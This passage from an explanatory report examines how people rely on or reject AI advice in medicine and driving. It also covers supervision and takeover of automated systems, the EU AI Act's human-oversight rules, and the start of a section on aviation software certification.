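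Others argue that good evidence of performance matters more than a readable model. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how. Waymo's cars contain opaque components and still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If a hospital rejects an opaque model that finds more cancers than any readable alternative, some patients will die as a result. In surveys cited in the same review, people valued interpretability but often put accuracy first, though their preference doesn't determine which model is safer.

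Being able to read a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice its errors, especially if it has hundreds of rules and the reader has only ten seconds to check them. Test results can also go out of date. Trials of a drug remain relevant for decades because the molecule stays the same, but a software update or a new scanner can suddenly change how a model performs.

The dispute is easier to settle for a particular use. A hospital could compare an opaque sepsis model with a simple points score on the same patients at several sites, with both set to raise the same number of alarms. If both catch the same number of cases in time, the hospital has little reason to accept the opacity. If the opaque model catches more, the hospital needs evidence that the advantage holds for later patients and leads to better treatment. Laws may require some transparency whatever the comparison shows.

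Engineers may have no readable model that recognises pedestrians well enough to compare with an opaque one. Whether to use the opaque model then depends on the permitted failure rate and on what else protects people. By the rule of three, an alert that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours would need about 3,000 failure-free hours of testing, which is realistic. No realistic test is long enough for a component whose failure alone could destroy an aircraft. A heat map can't replace the missing testing, so engineers would have to limit what the component can do or prove that the rest of the system can contain its errors.

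Showing explanations to operators is a separate decision and needs its own trial. Researchers would give two groups of pilots or radiologists the same AI outputs, with enough wrong ones to measure how many each group catches, and show explanations to only one group. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends telling users about a system's intended use, limits and uncertainty, so a third group could receive that information instead of an explanation. The trial should record how long each decision takes and count dangerous errors separately from harmless ones.

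## How people use AI advice, and when they follow it into error

Many AI systems in safety-critical work give advice and leave the decision to a person. Their safety depends on how often the advice is right and on what the person does with it. A radiologist, for example, can catch bad advice, but can also follow it or reject good advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes the two errors it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because software marked a harmless shadow. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software did not prompt them to, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software left it unmarked.

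The opposite fault is under-reliance, or rejecting good advice. Wong and colleagues cite medication warnings, which clinicians often override because so many are irrelevant. Ignoring a poor system is understandable. A nurse who dismissed every alert from Epic's first sepsis model would have been right about 88% of them, but would have wrongly dismissed the other 12%.

A measure that reduces either over-reliance or under-reliance on AI advice can increase the other. If a hospital warns its doctors that the software makes mistakes, they may reject more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. A study has to count both kinds of rejection to show whether the warning helped.

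### What 24 studies of users cover

The review of human-AI interaction by Bach and colleagues covers 24 studies from 2019 to 2023. Most (71%) come from healthcare, and no other industry accounts for more than three.

In 16 studies, the AI advised a person who made the decision. In four, a person and an AI system shared a task such as driving or operating a robot. Two studies treated the AI as a tool under the user's control, and two concerned robots that respond to people's emotions.

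The studies were small, with four to 129 users and an average of about 27. None of the systems had been proven in operation, which is the top level of the readiness scale. The reviewers placed four systems one level below that and 11 at the laboratory testing stage.

Bach and colleagues sorted the influences on how people use AI into seven factors. The table gives one finding for each.

| Factor | Example from the studies |
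|---|---|
| User characteristics | People unfamiliar with AI worked less well with it |
| Perceptions and attitudes | Users trusted a diagnosis of cancer more than an all-clear |
| Expectations and experience | Users reacted badly when the output contradicted their own conclusion |
| Interface and features | Users wanted an overview first, with more detail on request |
| How people use the AI | Clinicians could apply a blood transfusion calculator to patients it was not designed for |
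| Explainability | Explanations improved understanding but did not guarantee trust |
| AI output | Users wanted to see how confident the system was |

No study covered all seven factors, and some results conflict. Users worked 35% more efficiently with AI in one study but took 77 seconds longer in another, because they had to interpret and check the output.

The main weakness of the 24 studies is that 16 measured success only subjectively, through methods such as questionnaires and interviews about trust or workload. Seven added objective measures such as task time, and one used only eye movements. People's impressions can be wrong. In one study, users found a physical control more mentally demanding than a digital one, but their heart measurements showed no extra load. Bach and colleagues also cite an outside study in which people performed worse with the systems they liked and trusted most.

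This evidence can help designers decide what to test, but it can't show how often people follow wrong advice or whether anyone is harmed as a result. It also provides little information about long-term use, because studies in this field usually cover a single session or a short period. Too few studies come from outside healthcare to tell whether pilots or train controllers respond to AI as doctors do. Even within healthcare, results depend on who takes part. A robot for people with Parkinson's disease did well when students tried it, but patients had many problems that its developers had not foreseen.

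### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

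Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. These figures don't estimate how often radiologists would err in a clinic, because 30 per cent of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than from a system in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the answers. If wrong suggestions were rarer, radiologists would have fewer chances to follow a wrong one but also less reason to check. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't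 show how many of the 12 cases they would have rated correctly on their own.

A smaller study of omission errors did include that comparison. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This may be because the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not marked them, a pattern found by eye tracking and reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to routine screening.

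Larger experiments confirm that wrong AI advice makes people less accurate. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without help.

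Wrong advice may mislead people whether it comes from AI or from another person. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it either to AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount whichever source was named. If that holds more widely, hospitals could learn from how they already handle colleagues' second opinions.

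Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models that they are free to ignore. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult the model. The group whose advice contained serious errors in three of the six written cases reasoned less accurately than the group that received ordinary advice.

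Sánchez suggests that advice from a language model may be harder to check than a mark on a scan. A radiologist can look at the marked spot, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. None of the studies Sánchez reviewed tested this explanation directly.

### Benefits in practice, and good advice that goes unused

Results from real screening programmes are more encouraging than those from the experiments with planted errors. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two readers examine each one. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so even if automation bias caused some errors,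 the programme as a whole did not miss more cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

Doctors gained much less in a trial of difficult written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use ordinary reference sources with or without GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

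The physicians therefore missed most of the benefit the model could have given them. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial did not measure the cause. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, which raises the potential benefit but doesn't mean doctors will use the advice any better.

A study from Türkiye gives more direct evidence that people decline good advice. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed chest X-rays to 231 emergency physicians, first without AI and then with its marks. In the subtle cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, physicians initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After a correct AI alert, they chose to order a CT scan 211 of those times (62%) and did not the other 128 times. Some may have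 accepted the diagnosis without wanting a scan, so 128 is an upper limit on how often they rejected the alert.

### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

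When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were 55% accurate at spotting the fake reviews on their own and 69% accurate with the AI's help, still below the AI alone. At identifying birds, they were 81% accurate on their own and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, though they did not test this. If they are right, a person's final say could become less useful as AI gets better, at least for accuracy.

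Humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone at choosing between fixed options, which most diagnosis and alarm handling involves. They did significantly better at creating content, such as text or images.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), a larger synthesis, found a similar overall pattern for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched for studies, extracted the numbers from 420 papers and pooled them. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Almost none of the studies had been in the earlier analysis, so this evidence is largely new. The researchers checked only 30 papers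 themselves at each step, so they may have missed errors made by the AI agents.

Both analyses compare the combination with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher in each experiment. That is a demanding standard, because the winner may partly have been lucky when the scores are close, and a hospital has to choose before it knows the result. More importantly, the experiments cover many kinds of task and participant, and their results vary widely. The averages are a good reason to test the AI alone as well as the combination, but a hospital can't use them to determine which will do better on its own patients.

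### When a reviewer improves the result

Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer makes every final decision. The reviewer accepts 95% of the right answers and corrects 40% of the wrong ones.

Right answers accepted: 90 × 0.95 = 85.5

Wrong answers corrected: 10 × 0.40 = 4

Total right: 89.5

The AI alone would get 90 right, so the reviewer makes the result slightly worse. They rescue four cases but spoil 4.5.

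If a is the AI's accuracy, r the share of its right answers that the reviewer accepts, and c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, the accuracy of the pair is

a · r + (1 − a) · c

This is higher than a when

c > a · (1 − r) / (1 − a)

Here, review helps only if the reviewer corrects more than 45% of the wrong answers (0.90 × 0.05 / 0.10).

The calculation assumes that each case has one right answer, that rejecting a right answer always leads to a wrong decision, and that all errors are equally harmful. The last assumption is often false. If the four corrected errors were missed cancers and the 4.5 new errors led only to unnecessary scans, the review would be well worth having.

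A more accurate AI system is harder for a human reviewer to improve on. A reviewer who rejects 5% of the AI's right answers must correct more than 20% of its wrong answers to raise overall accuracy when the AI is 80% accurate, and more than 95% when it is 95% accurate. If the AI is 99% accurate, this reviewer can't improve on it, because in every 100 cases they reject about five right answers and there is only one wrong answer to correct.

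Under-reliance can cause more errors than automation bias. In the lung experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists without heat maps accepted 72.4% of the AI's correct outputs and overruled 57.7% of its wrong ones. At those rates, if the AI were right in 90 of 100 cases, the radiologists would correct about 6 of its 10 errors but reject almost 25 of its correct outputs, and would end up with about 71 cases right.

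A hospital needs many ordinary cases to measure how often reviewers correct an AI system's errors. If the system makes ten errors in 100 cases and the reviewer corrects four of them, the true correction rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Measuring it to within five percentage points would take about 370 AI errors, or some 3,700 ordinary cases. The hospital could instead add cases with known errors, but reviewers who notice the extra errors may check more carefully than usual.

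### Loss of skill

Reviewers may become worse at catching errors if they rely on AI for a long time. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, this raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

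Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their centres introduced it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

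The study doesn't establish that the AI caused the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Sánchez points out that the season or a wider trend could also have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas (the growths of most concern) per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after.

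Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, interpret the findings differently. If software reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and focus more on other parts of the job, such as viewing the whole bowel surface. This is harmful only if hospitals let the unaided skill decline while they still need it. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own findings hypothesis-generating rather than conclusive.

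The reply also raises a problem for the favourable trials. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, doctors in a trial's comparison group may perform below their old standard, which would exaggerate the benefit of the AI. If the fall to 22.4% is real and AI adds 8.1 points to that lower figure, doctors would find adenomas in 30.5% of examinations with AI, 2.1 points more than the 28.4% before it arrived. A centre would then have to use AI in about 74% of examinations to match its old overall rate. If AI instead adds 8.1 points to the original 28.4%, using it in about 43% of examinations would be enough.

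Later and longer studies have not found the same decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even without AI, and the others did not get worse. But the study was done at one centre, and developers of the software were on the research team. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Okumura group agrees that the result should be interpreted cautiously.

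The most useful follow-up is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
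|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods. But the uncertainty interval for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is possible. The inexperienced doctors clearly did better with AI, but there was no evidence that they learned anything lasting from it.

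Together, these studies make a large and universal loss of skill in colonoscopy unlikely, but skill may have declined at some centres. They are a poor guide to jobs in which people rarely work without AI, because the doctors in Poland still practised without it on some days. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling practice without AI and measuring performance with and without it separately. A hospital that measured only performance with AI would not notice a decline in unaided skill until the system failed.

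### Remedies

Bach and colleagues recommend, based on studies in their review, making people decide before they see the AI's advice. This makes sense because someone who has already committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's. The timing of advice may matter with language models too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports signs of over-reliance when suggestions arrived while doctors were still gathering information.

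There is still little evidence for deciding before seeing the AI's advice. The physicians in the Turkish X-ray study did this, and the AI then helped them find many of the collapsed lungs they had missed. But every AI output in that study was correct, so the results can't show whether an initial judgement protects against wrong advice. The study also had no comparison group that saw the AI output immediately. Deciding first also takes time, so it may be practical for a radiologist but not for a pilot with only seconds to respond.

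Another proposal is to display the AI's uncertainty. In a press release about the mammography experiment, the radiological society RSNA suggests showing the probability of each output. In principle, people could then check doubtful cases more carefully. But Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Some studies in the review by Bach and colleagues suggest that busy users accept advice more readily when the system shows high confidence. This is dangerous if the system is overconfident, because users are then less likely to check the errors it presents with high confidence.

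Researchers have not yet fairly tested whether training helps people resist wrong AI advice. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice could still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training, but they might have done even worse without the training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, has the same limitation, because all 60 of its physicians received training. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train only some of the doctors and then give all of them the same mixture of right and wrong advice. Teaching people about AI in general may be less useful than showing them the cases where their own system fails.

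Developers can also change when the AI gives advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a method that reduces automation bias by withholding some recommendations. It would work best if the software could identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong, but a missing recommendation can also mislead. The British screening readers overlooked cancers because the AI had not marked them, so a system that withholds advice needs to show that withheld advice is not an all-clear.

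A more thorough change is to divide the work between the person and the AI. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. By October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues had more evidence, and found that combinations with some division of labour did better compared with the stronger partner alone. This comparison was between different studies, so other differences between them may explain the result. Dividing the work also creates a safety risk, because nobody checks the AI's parts unless the organisation arranges it.

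## Supervising automated systems and taking control

Organisations usually provide that check by appointing a supervisor, who has to notice trouble and step in. Supervising a system is harder than judging its advice because the work doesn't pause. A radiologist can spend another minute on a doubtful scan, but a car keeps moving while its driver works out what has gone wrong.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a supervisor who is present but can't reduce either adds no safety.

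### From watching to acting

A supervisor's task has five steps, and each needs something different.

| Step | What the person needs | Example on a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Attention in the right place | The driver looks at the road |
| Detect | A visible sign of trouble, or an alarm | The lane markings disappear |
| Understand | Knowledge of the surroundings and the system's limits | The car can't follow this lane, and there is a lorry alongside |
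| Decide | At least one safe option | Slow down and stay in lane |
| Act | Controls within reach | The driver grips the wheel and brakes |

All five steps must be completed before harm becomes unavoidable. At Level 2, the driver does all of them. At Level 3, the car does the first two and sends a takeover request, so the driver may look away until the request comes. This fails if the car does not detect that it has reached its limit, for example when it misses a stationary lorry and so sends no request.

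### Why long monitoring weakens attention

During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer targets the longer they kept watch, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts. In his later laboratory task, which imitated a radar display, accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, later experiments found that it can begin within five minutes if the task is demanding. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still disagree about its cause. Some think monitoring uses up mental resources, while others think people become less alert because so little happens.

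Researchers also disagree about what changes in the observer. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes two possibilities using signal detection theory, which separates how well people perceive a signal from how readily they report it. Observers may become worse at telling a target from the background, or they may start to need stronger evidence before responding. In the second case, a supervisor might see the first sign of trouble but dismiss it because many earlier signs meant nothing.

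The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who gets little practice but has to handle the hardest cases. More reliable automation makes the problem worse by giving the operator even less practice. If a system needs help once in 1,000 hours, someone who supervises it for 1,500 hours a year will step in about three times in two years.

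Studies of cars with Level 2 automation partly confirm the loss of attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) analysed 41 studies with 1,482 participants. With the automation on, drivers paid less visual attention to the road and more to other things, by 0.51 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73). In simulators, they also did more unrelated tasks, such as using a phone, but studies on real roads found no clear difference overall. In one of the road studies, drivers used to such systems did more of these tasks when the automation was on, so short trials with newcomers may miss the problem.

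Drivers' mental workload was about the same with and without automation, so supervising the car doesn't seem to give them much of a rest, even though they watch the road less.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows which factors changed take-over time most when researchers compared two conditions in the same study.

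| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver was using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Driver's eyes were closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Driver had more time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Driver was taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
| Warning used sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The results for closed eyes and sound each come from five or fewer studies. A visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a film on a fixed screen, added only 0.29 seconds. Handheld devices delay drivers partly because they have to move their arms back to the controls, which in one experiment took longer than perceiving and processing the warning.

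Drivers with more time take longer to resume control because they use the extra time, for example to check the mirrors. A quick takeover can therefore be a sign of danger. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that faster takeovers were associated with harsher braking and steering, more variation in lane position and moderately more crashes. The two meta-analyses conflict on urgency. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations, while the 51-study analysis links urgent requests to takeover times 37% longer. They may have defined urgency differently, but the conflict is a reason not to base a warning system on either estimate.

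The slowest responses also matter more for safety than the average. Suppose drivers need 2.7 seconds on average to take control, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and their times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 140 would then need more than seven seconds, a common warning time in experiments. The real share is probably higher, because the published averages leave out drivers who never responded.

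### From touching the wheel to driving well

When measuring takeover time, many researchers count drivers as back in control once they have turned the steering wheel by two degrees or moved the brake pedal by a tenth of its travel. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reports two simulator experiments in which drivers needed eight to ten seconds after taking over to bring their steering and speed back to normal. Their heart rate and skin response took longer to settle.

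Adding this to the average takeover time gives a rough total of 11 to 13 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 360 to 420 metres in that time. It covers only 233 metres during a seven-second warning, so many drivers would still be steering unsteadily when they reached the hazard.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds for drivers to take control. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to start steering or braking, which left them 6 seconds of the recommended time. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, but warn that drivers may treat a very early warning as a false alarm. They expect results to improve with longer warnings up to a point and then slowly decline, but nobody has yet measured where that point is.

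Some cars give drivers far less time to take over. In the road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars sent a takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane. A driver who relied on that warning and took the average 2.72 seconds to respond would do so more than two seconds after the car had left its lane.

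Almost all the other figures come from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues used a real car. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) points out that simulators keep participants safe. But people in a simulator may respond more slowly because they know they can't be hurt, or faster because they expect a takeover. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with an average of 1.14 seconds, but those drivers may have been test staff waiting for something to go wrong. The experiments are better evidence that using a phone slows people down than of how many seconds an ordinary owner will need to take control.

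### Pilots, controllers and control rooms

Professional operators have advantages over drivers. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, follow written checklists and usually have a second pilot to share the work. They often have minutes to deal with a fault at cruising altitude, but less time shortly before landing. Most drivers have never practised a takeover, and their abilities vary in ways that ordinary driving tests don't measure. In *Highly automated driving*, for example, working memory was the most important factor in whether drivers took over successfully.

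Control room operators usually have even more time. Mussi and colleagues describe railway emergencies in which staff have minutes to respond, and air traffic supervisors who can plan some changes one or two hours ahead. Power grid engineers can simulate a remedy before they apply it. Several people often share a decision, and in power grids the operating rules set out in advance who leads. Unlike a driver with seven seconds to respond, an operator who is unsure can ask a colleague.

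These advantages could shrink as automation increases. If railways let AI reschedule trains automatically, supervisors would review its performance and adjust settings such as how long a delay must be to trigger a change. They could correct a pattern of bad decisions but might not see an individual mistake until after the trains had moved. In aviation, researchers are studying airliners with a single pilot, who would have no colleague in the cockpit to notice an error.

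Training also doesn't prevent boredom or fatigue. Researchers first noticed the vigilance decrement in radar operators, and *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* applies the same research to air traffic controllers.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, although these duties will not apply before December 2027. The Act reaches cars, trains and aircraft mostly indirectly, through those industries' own rules. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

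- understand its capacities and limits
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Oversight must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist for hiring software. One item on it is whether overseers know how to recognise unsuitable input data or conditions, which would be equally relevant in a hospital or on a railway.

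The law therefore requires more than a person's presence. Similarly, under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who monitors a system and can really intervene may protect people better than someone who takes part in every decision. It also says Article 14 is hard to apply mainly because there is no agreed measure of when oversight is effective enough.

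### Conditions for oversight to work

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier theory that overseers need four things: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own actions (which fatigue can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly.

Staff need the authority to intervene in practice as well as in the rulebook. A train controller with a stop button may hesitate to use it if managers criticise every unnecessary delay. An organisation can check for this problem by tracking how often staff intervene and what happens to them when they turn out to be wrong.

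Supervisors need to know both the work and how their particular system fails. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) finds 12 requirements in Article 14 and lists poor understanding of the system and insufficient skill as separate risks. An experienced radiologist may have the skill but not know that the software performs badly on images from one scanner. Practice also helps, and drivers took control one second faster on their second attempt.

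Even a well-trained supervisor needs enough time to complete every remaining step and for the action to take effect. Designers should therefore allow for slow responders and test the whole sequence with people who don't know when the failure will happen.

A usable interface gets the supervisor's attention and shows what has changed. The takeover experiments support using sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone. Warnings that indicated the direction of the hazard didn't make drivers respond faster, but they might help drivers choose the right response, which most of the studies didn't measure.

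Workload can be too high or too low. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. Marking tests is not safety-critical, but a controller who has to confirm hundreds of automated decisions has the same problem of too little time for each one. When operators have nothing to do for hours, the vigilance problem returns. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds that poor working conditions can reduce motivation and attention.

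### A real safeguard, or someone to blame

Critics argue that a human supervisor often protects the manufacturer more than the public. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites *Moral Crumple Zones*, in which Madeleine Clare Elish compares the supervisor to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the supervisor takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

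*Advancing Perspectives* (Flores, Paselk and McAndrew, 2024) summarises an ethical analysis by Holford, who argues that pilots keep ultimate responsibility for the aircraft even though automation has taken away much of their authority and their ability to respond in an emergency. Holford's analysis does not measure how often pilots fail.

An attentive operator could probably have avoided the Tempe crash or made it less severe, which is evidence that human supervision can help. But no driver could be expected to respond to a request to take control in half a second, as the lane-departure tests required.

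Both sides can be right about different failures of the same system. The share of failures that a supervisor corrects is

share corrected = T × D × R

where T is the share that leave enough time, D the share of those that the supervisor detects soon enough, and R the share of detected failures to which they respond correctly. Suppose that T is 60%, D is 80% and R is 90%. The supervisor then corrects 43% of failures, which is well worth having. Perfect attention and perfect responses would raise this only to 60%. In the other 40% of cases, nobody could have prevented the harm, and blaming the supervisor would be unfair and would leave the fault in place.

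A company should therefore estimate T before it counts a supervisor as a safeguard in its safety case. If T is close to zero for the most dangerous failures, having a supervisor doesn't justify a weaker technical standard. If T is high and accidents still happen, the company should look at attention, training and staffing.

After a crash, courts will also have to consider how much warning the driver had. Liang and colleagues point out that a very short warning may indicate a design fault. If the warning was long, the manufacturer may call the driver negligent, and the driver may reply that generous warnings encouraged complacency. They expect such disputes to depend heavily on data recorders, and they call for a standard way to interpret the logs.

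### Reaching a safe state without a person

If people can't respond in time, the system needs a fallback that doesn't depend on them. A Level 4 car must have one because there may be no driver ready to take over. A Level 3 car can also start slowing down when it issues a takeover request, which helps even if the driver eventually responds.

Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h detects a blocked lane 233 metres ahead, which is seven seconds away at that speed. If the car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the driver has ten seconds instead of seven, and the car reaches the obstacle at 48 km/h instead of 120. If it brakes at 2.4 metres per second squared, less than a third of what good brakes can manage on a dry road, it stops just before the obstacle without the driver's help.

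The calculation assumes that the car has detected the obstacle. Braking in response to a request can't help if perception has failed and no request comes. Stopping in a motorway lane also creates a hazard for the traffic behind, and a car that pulls over automatically can cause harm if it misjudges its surroundings, as a Cruise car did in San Francisco.

Power grids have a simpler fallback, in which equipment automatically disconnects a line that gets too hot. Mussi and colleagues describe how operators try to relieve an overloaded line before this happens. Disconnection protects the line even if nobody is paying attention, but the electricity then flows through other lines and may overload them, so a safe state for one part can endanger the rest of the network.

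People still oversee systems with automatic fallbacks, but over days or weeks instead of seconds. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. Staff look for patterns across many cases, such as a gradual loss of accuracy or a fallback that triggers too often at one junction, and then retrain the system, redesign it or restrict where it operates.

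## Why certification rules fit learned components badly, and what is replacing them

When staff retrain a system to correct a pattern of errors, someone has to decide whether the new version is safe to use. For aircraft and many medical devices, that decision depends on certification, a formal finding by a regulator or approved body that a product meets the safety rules for its use. Most of these rules assume that a programmer wrote the software line by line.

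### What DO-178C checks

The mismatch is clearest in aviation. Manufacturers who want approval for aircraft software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, from A, where a software failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. There are 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D, and many of them concern tracing, test coverage or the control of changes.

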